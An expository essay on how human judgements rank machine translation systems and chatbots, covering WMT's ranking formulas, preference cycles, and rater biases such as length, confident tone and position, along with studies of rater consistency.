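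WMT also used this ranking as the ground truth for automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2012), in *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, call automatic measures "an imperfect substitute for human assessment" and treat the human evaluation as primary. To grade a metric, they ranked the systems by its scores and computed Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking:

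ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of systems, and each d is the difference between a system's two ranks. A metric scores 1 if it ranks the systems exactly as the raters did and −1 if it reverses their order. The calculation needs a complete human ranking, so WMT had to produce one whether or not the judgements supported it.

### From ranked sentences to ranked systems

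In 2010 and 2011, WMT raters ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. WMT then split each ranking into pairs. Five translations form ten pairs, so 837 rankings in the 2010 French–English task yielded 8,294 pairwise results (a few rankings were incomplete).

A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so WMT's data cannot show whether any rater's pairwise choices would form one. Ranking may even hide such cycles, since Butler and Pogrebna's students ordered three lotteries differently when they ranked them all at once. Cycles appear in WMT's data only when someone adds up rankings of different sentences by different people. These are majority cycles in which the "voters" are sentences as well as raters. The three orders in Condorcet's panel could come from one careful person who ranks the same three systems on three sentences and finds that each system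 does best on a different one.

### Ties and reference translations

Until 2011, WMT scored each system by the share of its pairwise results that were wins or ties:

score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses).

Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, objected that counting ties as wins rewards a system for resembling its competitors. Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, illustrate this with two equally good systems, A and B. Each wins a third of their comparisons and the remaining third are ties, so both score 2/3. If someone enters a copy of B under another name, B always ties with the copy and its score rises to 5/6, while A's stays at 2/3.

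Something similar happened in the 2010 English–Czech task. CU-Bojar, a system from Charles University in Prague, scored 65.6%, and a commercial system called PC-Trans scored 62.1%. CU-Bojar tied more often, so counting only outright wins reverses the order, with 45.0% for CU-Bojar and 49.4% for PC-Trans. Bojar and colleagues proposed ignoring ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. Both systems score 57% by that formula.

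Their other main objection concerned the reference, a human translation that WMT included among the entries to catch careless raters. It won or tied 96% of its comparisons, so a system that was compared with it often by chance would lose more often. In the English–German task, systems that appeared alongside the reference more often did tend to score lower (a correlation of −0.43). But across all eight language pairs the correlation was only −0.11, and in four of them it was positive, so the evidence that the reference distorted the rankings in general is weak.

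Bojar and colleagues also found that the official order could contradict direct comparisons. CU-Tecto, another system from Charles University, beat CU-Bojar 37 times, lost 29 and tied 15, yet ranked below it. To find out which was better, six people, including an author of each system, compared the two systems' translations of the 63 sentences behind those results. Three preferred CU-Bojar more often and three preferred CU-Tecto. All six gave the same verdict on only 24% of the sentences. In another case, two systems had produced identical Czech sentences, and one rater ranked one copy second and the other fifth.

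### Cycles in 16 of 25 tasks

Any score that pools a system's results against all opponents depends on which opponents it was compared with. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, therefore used the head-to-head results instead, recording for each pair of systems which one won more comparisons and by how many. If these results contain no cycle, the system that beats all the others ranks first, the one that beats all the remaining systems ranks second, and so on.

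Only nine of the 25 tasks from 2010 and 2011 had no cycles. Eight of those nine were contests between programs that combine the output of several translation systems, and they had between two and eight entries. Two of these eight had only two entries, which cannot form a cycle. The remaining 17 of the 25 tasks all had at least eight entries, and 16 of them contained a cycle.

### The minimum feedback arc set

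When the results contain cycles, every ranking contradicts some of them. Lopez proposed choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. This means removing every cycle by reversing the set of results with the smallest total margin, which mathematicians call the minimum feedback arc set. Reversing a 12–9 win adds three votes to the total.

Suppose that raters compare four systems with these results:

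| Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 |
| B | C | 6 |
| B | D | 5 |
| C | A | 3 |
| D | A | 2 |
| C | D | 1 |

There are two cycles of three: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A; and A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. A's win over B belongs to both, so reversing it breaks both. It also breaks the longer cycle A, B, C, D, so no cycle remains and the ranking is B, C, D, A. This reversal takes 4 votes. Reversing the narrowest result in each cycle of three instead, C's win over A and D's win over A, takes 3 + 2 = 5 votes and gives the ranking A, B, C, D.

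A has dropped from first to last because of one vote and now ranks below B, even though A beat B. If this ranking became the ground truth, a metric that preferred A to B would score lower for agreeing with the raters.

The number of possible orders grows from 24 for four systems to more than 10²⁵ for 25 systems. No known method solves large problems of this kind quickly in every case. Lopez's program builds rankings from the top and, each time it places a system, adds the margins by which any unplaced system beat it. When two partial rankings contain the same systems, it keeps the one with the smaller total, because placing the rest will add the same amount to both. WMT's data had few enough cycles for the program to solve all 25 tasks in a few minutes.

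Several rankings can tie for the lowest penalty. Callison-Burch and colleagues describe a case in which A beats B 20–0, B beats C 40–20 and C beats A 60–40. Every margin is 20, so the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B have the same penalty. They proposed a variant that scores each ranking by multiplying the win rates it relies on. For A–B–C, these are 100% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 40% for A over C, giving a score of 0.27. C–A–B scores 0.20 and B–C–A scores 0, so the variant chooses A–B–C.

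### How far the official rankings departed from the votes

The 2010 French–English task, with 24 systems, was the hardest to put in order. Even the best ranking contradicted 61 votes, the sum of the margins in 24 pairs. The ranking from WMT's official formula contradicted 107. A variant that counted only outright wins and left out the reference contradicted 108, and the formula Bojar and colleagues recommended contradicted 118. Across all 25 tasks, the rankings contradicted 396 votes in total under Lopez's method, 1,140 under the official formula, 1,215 under the variant and 979 under Bojar's formula. Lopez's method was bound to have the lowest total because it is designed to minimise this number. These totals show how far the formulas' rankings were from the best possible fit to the votes, but not that Lopez's rankings were closer to the systems' true quality.

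The rankings had a problem besides cycles. The 2011 English–Czech task was the only large task without a cycle, and a system called CU-Mareček beat each of the other nine systems. Both the official formula and Bojar's still ranked CU-Mareček third.

Lopez gives a small example of how a formula can miss an order in the data. Suppose that A always beats B, C and D, B always beats C and D, and C always beats D. B meets A three times and C and D once each, so it wins two comparisons out of five. C meets A and B once each and D twice, so it wins two out of four. Although B always beats C, the official formula ranks C higher because B met A, the strongest opponent, more often.

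### Small samples or real cycles

WMT's raters compared each pair of systems only a few times. In the 2010 French–English task, they made 8,294 comparisons across 300 pairs (24 systems and the reference), or about 28 per pair. About one in six comparisons in that year's tasks was a tie, which leaves roughly 23 decisive votes per pair. If two systems are equally good, the standard deviation of the margin after 23 votes is √23, or almost five. Chance could easily explain any one of the 24 pairwise results that Lopez's best ranking contradicted, since none had a margin above six votes and 11 had a margin of one.

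The 2011 English–Czech task had about 325 results per pair, the most of the 17 large tasks, and was the only one without a cycle. This is what we would expect if noise caused the cycles, but one task is weak evidence. Cycles are also likely when systems are close in quality. Even with just five equally good systems, the results will contain at least one cycle 88% of the time, so finding cycles in 16 of the 17 tasks is much less striking than it sounds.

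The pairwise results were not independent either. Each ranking produced ten of them, and each rater saw three consecutive sentences from the same document, so a rater's tastes or a system's luck with one document could affect many results at once. This made the effective sample smaller than the number of results. Lopez listed these sources of error but did not estimate how many cycles they would cause.

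Hopkins and May took up this point. They noted that a run of strong opponents harms a system's score only if the comparisons are few or unevenly distributed, and that Lopez had not checked whether they were. They also objected that researchers kept inventing rankings without any way to tell which was best. A ranking by itself makes no testable prediction, because it does not say how often one system should beat another. They proposed estimating that probability instead:

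P(A over B) = sum over all texts and raters of P(text) × P(rater) × P(A over B for that text and rater).

The formula shows that "better" depends on which texts the systems translate and for whom. It also shows that even if each rater has a transitive order for each text, the averaged probabilities can form a majority cycle. More votes would remove cycles caused by noise, but not this kind.

Hopkins and May compared models by fitting them to some of the judgements and testing them on at least 2,000 others from the same task. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the raters' choices. A model that assigns equal probabilities to a win, a loss and a tie has a perplexity of 3.

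One of their models estimated each pair's probabilities separately, so it could represent any cycle. Another gave each system a single average ability and, like the Bradley–Terry model, could not represent cycles. On the 2010 and 2011 data, the single-ability model predicted new judgements best. This is the most direct evidence that the cycles in WMT's results were mostly noise, but it does not rule out real ones. Hopkins and May fitted the models to at most 3,200 comparisons, and with so few per pair, the model that treats each pair separately will do badly even if some cycles are real.

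They also re-examined the English–Czech task. According to the single-ability model, CU-Mareček and the two systems that WMT had ranked above it were so close that any order among them was arbitrary. The data supported only four broad levels of quality. The human reference was alone at the top, followed by a group of six systems, a group of three, and a single system at the bottom. CU-Mareček had beaten every other system, but this was weak evidence that it was the best.

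### What the choice of ranking does to a metric's grade

When systems are close in quality, the formula used to rank them can decide which metric looks accurate. In one 2011 task, entrants tuned the same translation system to different metrics, producing eight very similar competitors. Lopez found a correlation of only 0.19 between the ranking by the official formula and the ranking by outright wins, although both came from the same human judgements. A metric that perfectly reproduced one ranking would therefore have scored 0.19 against the other.

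The effect is usually smaller. For the 2012 English–German task, Callison-Burch and colleagues published five rankings of the same 15 systems. Bojar's formula ranked an anonymous online service first and a rule-based system third, while Lopez's method ranked the rule-based system first. The rule-based system had beaten the online service by 45% to 42% and tied with the system that the formula ranked second. Neither result was statistically significant, but Lopez's method treated the win as certain. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The choice of method alone could therefore lower a metric's score by 0.04, which matters only when metrics are very close.

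WMT adopted Bojar's formula in 2012 and stopped including reference translations in the comparisons. The organisers acknowledged that they generally had too few judgements to rank the systems unambiguously. In most language pairs, only about 40% of the head-to-head results were significant at the 1% level.

### Clusters instead of a full order

In a presentation of the 2015 results, the organisers called a complete ranking "somewhat bogus". Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) gave two reasons in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*: many systems used similar technology, and Lopez had found cycles. They reported clusters of systems instead, and did not claim to know the order within a cluster.

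To form the clusters, they drew 1,000 random samples from the judgements, with replacement, and ranked the systems using each one. They discarded each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks, leaving 950 that gave a range, such as second to fifth. They put systems with overlapping ranges in the same cluster. The number of clusters depends on how clearly the data separate the systems. In 2015, the 15 English–Czech systems fell into 12 clusters, while one Finnish–English cluster contained seven systems.

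Clusters deal with cycles caused by noise, because systems that are too close to separate don't have to be ranked against each other. But they do not guarantee that every system in a higher cluster beats every system in a lower one. WMT computed the ranks with TrueSkill, a method developed for ranking game players. TrueSkill gives each system a single average strength, so it cannot represent cycles.

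Raters in 2015 also ranked distinct translations instead of systems. If two systems produced the same sentence, the rater saw it once and both systems received the same rank. This prevented raters from giving identical sentences different ranks, an error that Bojar and colleagues had found in 2010.

### Scores instead of rankings

That same year WMT began testing a return to direct scores, which later replaced rankings. By 2024 its raters were marking the errors in each translation and then scoring it from 0 to 100. WMT can average these scores for each system, and the averages always rank the systems in a consistent order, apart from ties.

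This removes cycles from the results but doesn't show that raters' preferences are transitive. The nine quality scores used earlier to illustrate counting wins could also be three systems' scores on three sentences. The systems' averages would tie, but their head-to-head wins would form a cycle. The averages are meaningful only if a one-point difference represents the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale.

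A rater who scores translations one at a time may mark an error in one and miss the same error in another. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in two translations side by side. For English–German, agreement on which was better rose from 0.23 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the translators only chose the better translation, without marking errors, agreement was 0.24, so most of the gain came from combining comparison with error marking.

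WMT's current method also combines the two. Raters see several translations of a document together, mark the errors in each and score it. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Contrastive ESA* on nine English–Japanese systems and a human translation. Raters took 54 seconds per passage when they saw three translations at a time, compared with 78 seconds when they saw one. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. But individual raters did not become more consistent. When they scored the same translation twice, their two scores differed by an average of 10.5 points with three translations on screen and 9.7 with one.

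The number of translations on screen also affected the ranking. The human translation came fifth when raters saw one at a time and third when they saw three. The systems it overtook had led it by at most one point, far less than the typical disagreement between raters. Zouhar and colleagues also found that a translation scored slightly lower when a stronger one appeared beside it.

WMT (2026) used this method in its latest contest. Raters cannot compare every system's translation on one screen, so a system's result may still depend on which other systems are shown with it. Lopez had made the same complaint about the old formulas, but the effect should be much smaller with this method.

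*In the Blind* (2026) reports that the released data cover 48 systems and 102,060 scored items. These scores are again the ground truth for automatic metrics, which WMT now grades by how well they correlate with human scores for individual passages as well as for whole systems. Only about 19% of the translations that *In the Blind* analysed had more than one human annotation, so most have no second score to check the first against.

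## Planted flaws and decoration: which rater biases can cause cycles

More votes will remove cycles caused by random error, but not a bias that raters share. Researchers have measured several such biases in people who compare written answers, including a preference for length, confident wording and attractive presentation. A bias causes cycles only if it depends on which two answers the rater is comparing or on how the screen presents them. A rater who always picks the longer answer, for example, is biased but still makes transitive choices.

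### Planted errors

Researchers can find out what raters notice by planting a flaw in an answer and seeing how often it loses. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited the answers by hand. Six versions were about 100 words long. One was correct, three had factual errors of increasing severity, one had spelling mistakes and one had bad grammar. The other six followed the same pattern at about 50 words each. The major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

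Wu and Aji compared every version with every other version in both display orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowdworkers judged an average of 14 each, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

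| Version | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

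Among crowdworkers, several major factual errors lowered an answer's rating by about 50 points on average, while halving its length lowered it by about 93. Their ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. Experts penalized major errors (234 points) more than halved length (154 points), but their ratings are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons. A longer answer usually contains more information, so some of the preference for length may be reasonable.

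Even when asked only about accuracy, the crowdworkers rated the short correct answer (963) almost the same as the short answer with major errors (955), while the experts gave them 1040 and 787. GPT-4 and Claude-1, the LLM judges Wu and Aji tested in 2023, separated the versions more sharply than people did, but GPT-4 still rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one.

Chen and colleagues measured bias more directly in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). They added errors, fake references or attractive formatting to answers and recorded how often raters changed their choice. These changes swayed both human raters and LLM judges, to varying degrees.

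*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) describes a similar 2009 experiment with examiners, in which Bramley prepared 40 pairs of chemistry exam scripts that differed in a single feature. Examiners ranked scripts with blank answers lower than scripts with wrong answers, although neither kind of answer earns marks. The difference was equivalent to about two marks but was not statistically significant. The quality of the written English made little difference.

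### Confident wording

Raters may also overlook an error because of how an answer presents it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer in either a cautious or an authoritative tone. Crowdworkers then marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
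|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. The samples for each tone were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. More assertive answers also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), although this could be partly because better answers sound more assured.

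### Why a fixed bonus cannot create a cycle

Let q(x) be the quality of answer x, and let b(x) be a bonus that a biased rater gives it, for instance for its length. The rater's impression of the answer is then

s(x) = q(x) + b(x),

and the rater prefers x to y if s(x) is greater than s(y). As with Bradley–Terry scores, these impressions cannot form a cycle, because the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A always add up to zero and so cannot all be positive:

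[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0.

The bonus may put the answers in the wrong order, but it is still an order.

The bonus can depend on the answer in a complicated way. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the penalty for an error depended on the answer's tone. But the penalty doesn't depend on which other answer the rater compares it with, so a bias of this kind is transitive. Researchers who simulate biased raters sometimes also assume that bias depends on each answer alone. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), for example, represents bias by raising or lowering the scores of randomly chosen texts by a fixed amount, so any cycles in such a simulation must come from noise.

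However, a fixed bonus can change how many cycles random error produces. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 form a cycle about 13% of the time. If the two weaker answers are longer and their length bonuses raise both scores to 2, each comparison has even odds and the rate rises to 25%. If the best answer is also the longest, the bonus widens its lead and the rate falls, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that raters are unbiased.

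Now add a term k(x, y) that favours x only in its comparison with y. The lead of x over y becomes

s(x) − s(y) + k(x, y).

Around the circle the scores cancel as before, but the new terms remain:

k(A, B) + k(B, C) + k(C, A).

Without random error, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A can occur only if this sum is positive. Position bias and shifting attention can each make it positive.

### Position bias

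A rater who always picks the answer shown first will produce a cycle if the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A. A weaker position bias can do the same. If the answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and being shown first adds 3, then A leads B by 1 + 3 = 4, B leads C by 4, and C leads A by −2 + 3 = 1. If being shown first added only 1.5, A would beat C and there would be no cycle. In this display order, position bias creates a cycle only if it exceeds the score gap between the best answer and the worst.

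When a rater compares three equally good answers in pairs, the three pairs can appear in eight combinations of display orders. In two of these, each answer appears first once, so a rater who always picks the first answer produces a cycle. If the order is random, this happens 25% of the time, which is also the cycle rate for a rater who flips a coin. The cycle rate therefore can't distinguish these raters, but showing each pair in both orders can. The position-biased rater picks the same position twice in every pair, while the coin-flipper does so in half of them. Using both orders also removes position bias from the totals, because each answer in a pair wins once.

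### How strong position bias is in people

Some raters choose by position alone. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) lists 20 position-biased raters in a task with images. Thirteen of them chose the left-hand option every time, including one who did so 96 times in a row. Such raters were rarer in a task where raters judged which of two texts was harder to read. Six of the 346 raters showed a position bias, and they made 115 of the 8,000 comparisons.

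Average effects for text are small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each pair of chatbot answers. The second answer won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, so even this gap may not reflect bias.

If the whole gap were due to position, the second of two equal answers would win about 53% of the time. With three equal answers compared in pairs, and each shown second once, the probability of a cycle would be 0.53³ + 0.47³, or about 25.3%, compared with 25% for coin flips. A position bias of this size would add almost no cycles, even in this display order, which makes them most likely.

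Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested position bias more directly. Their 75 crowdworkers each compared 15 pairs of answers in both orders. For whichever position, first or second, showed the stronger effect, the workers picked it both times in 20% of pairs, while random choice would give about 25%. This suggests a good deal of random error but is no evidence of position bias. Counting both positions, the workers could have reversed their preference in up to 40% of pairs. By the rule that noise produces half as many cycles as reversals, they would have produced cycles in up to 20% of triples.

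Other results on position bias are mixed. Wu and Aji's experts favoured the second answer, while their paper describes the crowdworkers both as almost unbiased and as preferring the first. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) tested whether students who compared classmates' projects favoured those they had seen earlier or later, and found no significant difference from simulated choices. None of these experiments measured whether position bias led to cycles, so that link is only inferred.

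A message shown beside the answers can work in the same way. Koo and colleagues told raters that 85% of people believed one of the two systems was better, then showed the pair again with the claim attached to the other system. Raters followed the false claim both times in 47% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choice. An irrelevant remark, such as that a system likes to eat apples and oranges, had a smaller effect (35%). If false majorities favoured A over B, B over C and C over A, a rater who followed them would produce a cycle. Koo and colleagues did not test this, and it matters mainly where raters can see other people's votes.

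### Attention to the most visible difference

Randomising the order does not help if the bias depends on the contents of the two answers. Suppose a rater judges two answers only by the quality on which they differ most.

| Answer | Formatting | Detail | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

- **A or B?** They differ by 4 on formatting and by 2 on the other qualities. The rater looks at formatting and picks A.
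- **B or C?** The largest difference is in detail, so the rater picks B.
- **C or A?** The largest difference is in accuracy, so the rater picks C.

This cycle does not depend on the equal totals. If C's accuracy rose to 5, C would have the highest total but would still lose to B on detail. Choosing the answer that is better on more qualities would reverse the cycle, because the losing answer in each pair is better on two of the three. In the lexicographic semiorder that Tversky studied, the size of a difference also determines which attribute counts.

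Factual errors could produce cycles because a rater may notice an error only when another answer contradicts it. For example, a rater might compare three answers about the history of a bridge. A is detailed and confident but gives the wrong opening date, B is clear but gives no date, and C gives the right date in clumsy prose. The rater prefers A to B because A is more informative, and B to C because B is easier to read. When A and C appear together, their dates conflict, so the rater looks up the date and picks C, which completes the cycle.

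There is some evidence that raters shift their attention in this way. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* cites a study by Lesterhuis and colleagues in which teachers considered many aspects of argumentative texts, but not every aspect in each decision. It also cites a review by Curcin and colleagues, which suggests that examiners may have used blank answers to tell scripts apart quickly, regardless of the finer details. Song and colleagues' translators agreed more when they marked errors in two texts side by side, which also suggests that a second text can change what people notice in the first.

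None of this work shows that shifting attention makes raters' choices cyclic. Tversky's experiments with gambles give some support for this link, but for written answers it is still only an inference. Repeating the comparisons would not reveal such a bias, but a researcher could test for it by pointing out the differences that raters neglected and checking whether the cycle disappears.

### Contrast and carry-over

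A strong answer can make the one beside it look worse, as Zouhar and colleagues found with translations. This contrast effect depends on the pair, but in its simplest form it does not cause cycles. Suppose that each answer loses a fraction c of its rival's score. The lead of x over y is then

[s(x) − c·s(y)] − [s(y) − c·s(x)] = (1 + c)[s(x) − s(y)].

Contrast makes the gap between two answers look larger but doesn't change which one is ahead. To create a cycle, contrast would have to affect some qualities or some pairs more than others.

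Earlier items can also influence a judgement. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found effects in both directions. Workers who scored translations tended to carry over part of the previous score. After a high-scoring translation, the next one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order.

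In tasks with two possible answers, workers tended to switch answers from one item to the next. One task asked which of two events happened first, so its format was close to a pairwise comparison. Among workers who agreed with experts at least 60% of the time, the odds of a given answer were 43% lower if they had just given it. In a task about whether one sentence followed from another, the odds were 16% lower. This could be a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of identical answers to end.

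Other reports of order effects are less precise. Beck et al. (2024) also found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that judgements changed with the order of the items. One rater in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a text seemed less subjective than it otherwise would have when it followed several highly subjective ones.

A habit of switching can create a cycle, much as position bias can. Suppose a rater compares three equally good answers and picks the first one shown, then the second, then the first. If the pairs appear as A–B, C–B and C–A, the rater picks A, B and C, which is a cycle. With random display orders, this again happens 25% of the time. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a different random order, so that sequence effects average out when results are pooled. One worker's choices can still form a cycle. The experiments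 measured sequence effects on scores and labels, so the effect of sequence on cycles in people is unknown.

### Fatigue

Tired raters probably make more random errors. If accuracy p fell from 90% to 70% on every pair, the expected cycle rate, p(1 − p), would rise from 9% to 21%. But fatigue could also reduce cycles, because a rater who stops reading carefully and always picks the longer answer will become more consistent.

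The available measurements show little sign of fatigue. In Mathur and colleagues' translation task, the influence of the previous score shrank as workers went through 100 items. For the most reliable workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues take this as a sign of learning. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a 2026 study of writing style, slipped 80 repeated items into the work of two people labelling text, who kept their original label on 61 and 67 of them. One used the label "annoying" at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work. The other's rate rose between two batches labelled on different days but was steady within each.

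Neither study asked people to choose the better of two answers, so we can only guess how fatigue affects pairwise preferences and cycles in them. Long chatbot answers take far more effort to compare than single sentences or translations, so raters may tire sooner.

### Figures and accuracy in data science reports

The answers in these experiments were mostly short, and the raters had no personal use for them. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied people with more at stake. On its website, users submit their own data and a question about it, and two language models each produce a full analysis. The user picks the better one before learning which models wrote them. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

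Analyses with more figures and tables tended to win. Sun and colleagues compared the two analyses in each vote on nine measurable features, and allowed for differences in strength between the models. An advantage of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied an analysis's odds of winning by 1.68, which would raise an even chance to 63%. The multiplier was 1.58 for tables and 1.59 for running time. Word count and page count had no clear effect after controlling for the other features. Figures can make results easier to understand, so users who favored analyses with more of them were not necessarily biased.

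Their statistical model also shows which influences could produce a cycle. It predicts the log odds that the analysis in position A wins as

δ + (difference in model strength) + (weighted differences in features).

Here δ is any advantage of being in position A. For three analyses of the same data, the differences in strength and features cancel when summed around the cycle, leaving 3δ if each analysis appears once in position A. In this model, a liking for figures is a fixed bonus, so only position can favour a cycle. Sun and colleagues assigned positions at random and did not report δ.

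Sun and colleagues had three LLMs, MiMo V2.6 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, judge 500 of the pairs. Each agreed with the human vote on 66% to 67% of them. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the LLM judges did so 56.7% of the time on average.

In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the three judges chose it in 78.4%, 67.6% and 78.4%. This is weak evidence that people put presentation before accuracy. With only 37 pairs, the users' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, so they may have had no overall preference for the better figures. The judges also decided which report was more correct, so it is unsurprising that they usually chose it, and no independent expert confirmed that they were right.

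Users' stated reasons suggest that different qualities decided different votes. Of the 1,751 votes with a reason, 60.9% mentioned completeness, 48.5% accuracy and 31.8% better charts. The order of the models also changed with the reason, with GPT-5.6 Sol first among votes that mentioned accuracy and Claude Opus 5 first among those that mentioned completeness or charts. Cycles can arise under these conditions, but the reasons came from different people with different tasks. Each vote also compared only two analyses of a user's data, so it cannot show whether that user's preferences would have formed a cycle if there had been a third.

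## HUMAINE: what decides people's votes between chatbots

A vote for one chatbot over another doesn't show whether the winner was better in every way or only on balance. In HUMAINE, a continuing study of how the public experiences AI, voters judge several qualities separately. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* gives the results up to June 2026, when 23,707 people in the UK and US had cast 50,769 votes, excluding ties, on 51 models.

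Each participant picks a topic and writes messages that go to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, participants choose the better model, or call a tie, on task performance, communication style, conversation flow, and trust and safety, and then overall. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe this procedure in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which covers an earlier run with 28 models. In that run, 65% of the judgements on trust and safety were ties, compared with only 10% of the overall judgements.

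Prolific sells access to human participants and argues in *Not every gap in your model needs the same kind of human*, a sales page for AI developers, that automation stops working once judgement becomes subjective. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that people's votes are hard to predict.

### The 66% limit on prediction

Prolific tried to predict each vote from the conversation. Its main method used features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. It was right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other methods did no better, or hardly any better:

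| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Features and quality scores | About 66% |
| Numerical summaries of what the text is about | About 59% |
| An LLM judge reading both conversations, including with the voter's past reasoning | Changed accuracy by about one point |
| Sorting voters into hidden groups with different preferences | No gain |
| New features suggested by a language model | 1.4 points worse |

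For the last of these, a language model was given the winning side and generated an explanation for the win, for example that the winner named its sources. Prolific turned the explanations into features and had those features scored again without revealing the winner. The features no longer helped, so the explanations were probably plausible stories fitted to a known result.

Most of the errors came from close calls. The study's algorithm makes these more common by favouring pairs of models whose result is hard to predict. The same method might therefore do better than 66% on pairs chosen at random.

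Some votes may also depend on things a transcript leaves out. Participants watched the answers appear on screen, and in their comments some praised a model for being fast or complained that it was slow. Speed is not among the features Prolific lists.

The 66% limit cannot show whether the remaining votes were random or had reasons that nobody measured. A good predictor could be right only 66% of the time even if participants had a stable reason for every vote, because the data might capture only some of those reasons. It would also be right 66% of the time if participants voted partly at random, with a 66% chance of choosing the better answer in every pair.

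Asking the same people to repeat the same comparisons would separate the two cases. With stable reasons, they would make the same choice every time. With random choices, they would repeat themselves only when they were right twice or wrong twice:

0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55, or 55%.

If some pairs are easier than others, random choice can produce a higher repeat rate, but never above 66%. In the extreme case, everyone agrees on 32% of pairs and flips a coin on the other 68%. The best predictor is right on all of the first group and half of the second, or 66% overall, and people repeat their choices at the same rate. If errors are independent and people don't remember their first answer, a repeat rate clearly above 66% would show that people have stable reasons that the predictor missed.

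Prolific had not run this test. People who returned to the study received new pairs of models, so the existing votes contain no repeats. The company says it plans to have the same people make the same comparisons twice.

### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports a small test of this kind. People compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that drew on personal facts about them and one that did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

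| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The sample is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones, and the true overall consistency rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 78%. The researchers also selected pairs with large differences, so people may be less consistent on ordinary ones. However, a participant who switched to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so fewer than 32% may have reversed their preference outright.

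If all 32% were reversals, random error alone would, by the rule given earlier, produce cycles in about 16% of triples of chatbot answers.

People are also inconsistent when they sort texts into categories. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowdworkers did four labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive, and repeated them two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement between workers on these items may therefore come from each worker's own inconsistency. The items were unusually difficult because the researchers chose ones on which earlier raters had disagreed. A search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

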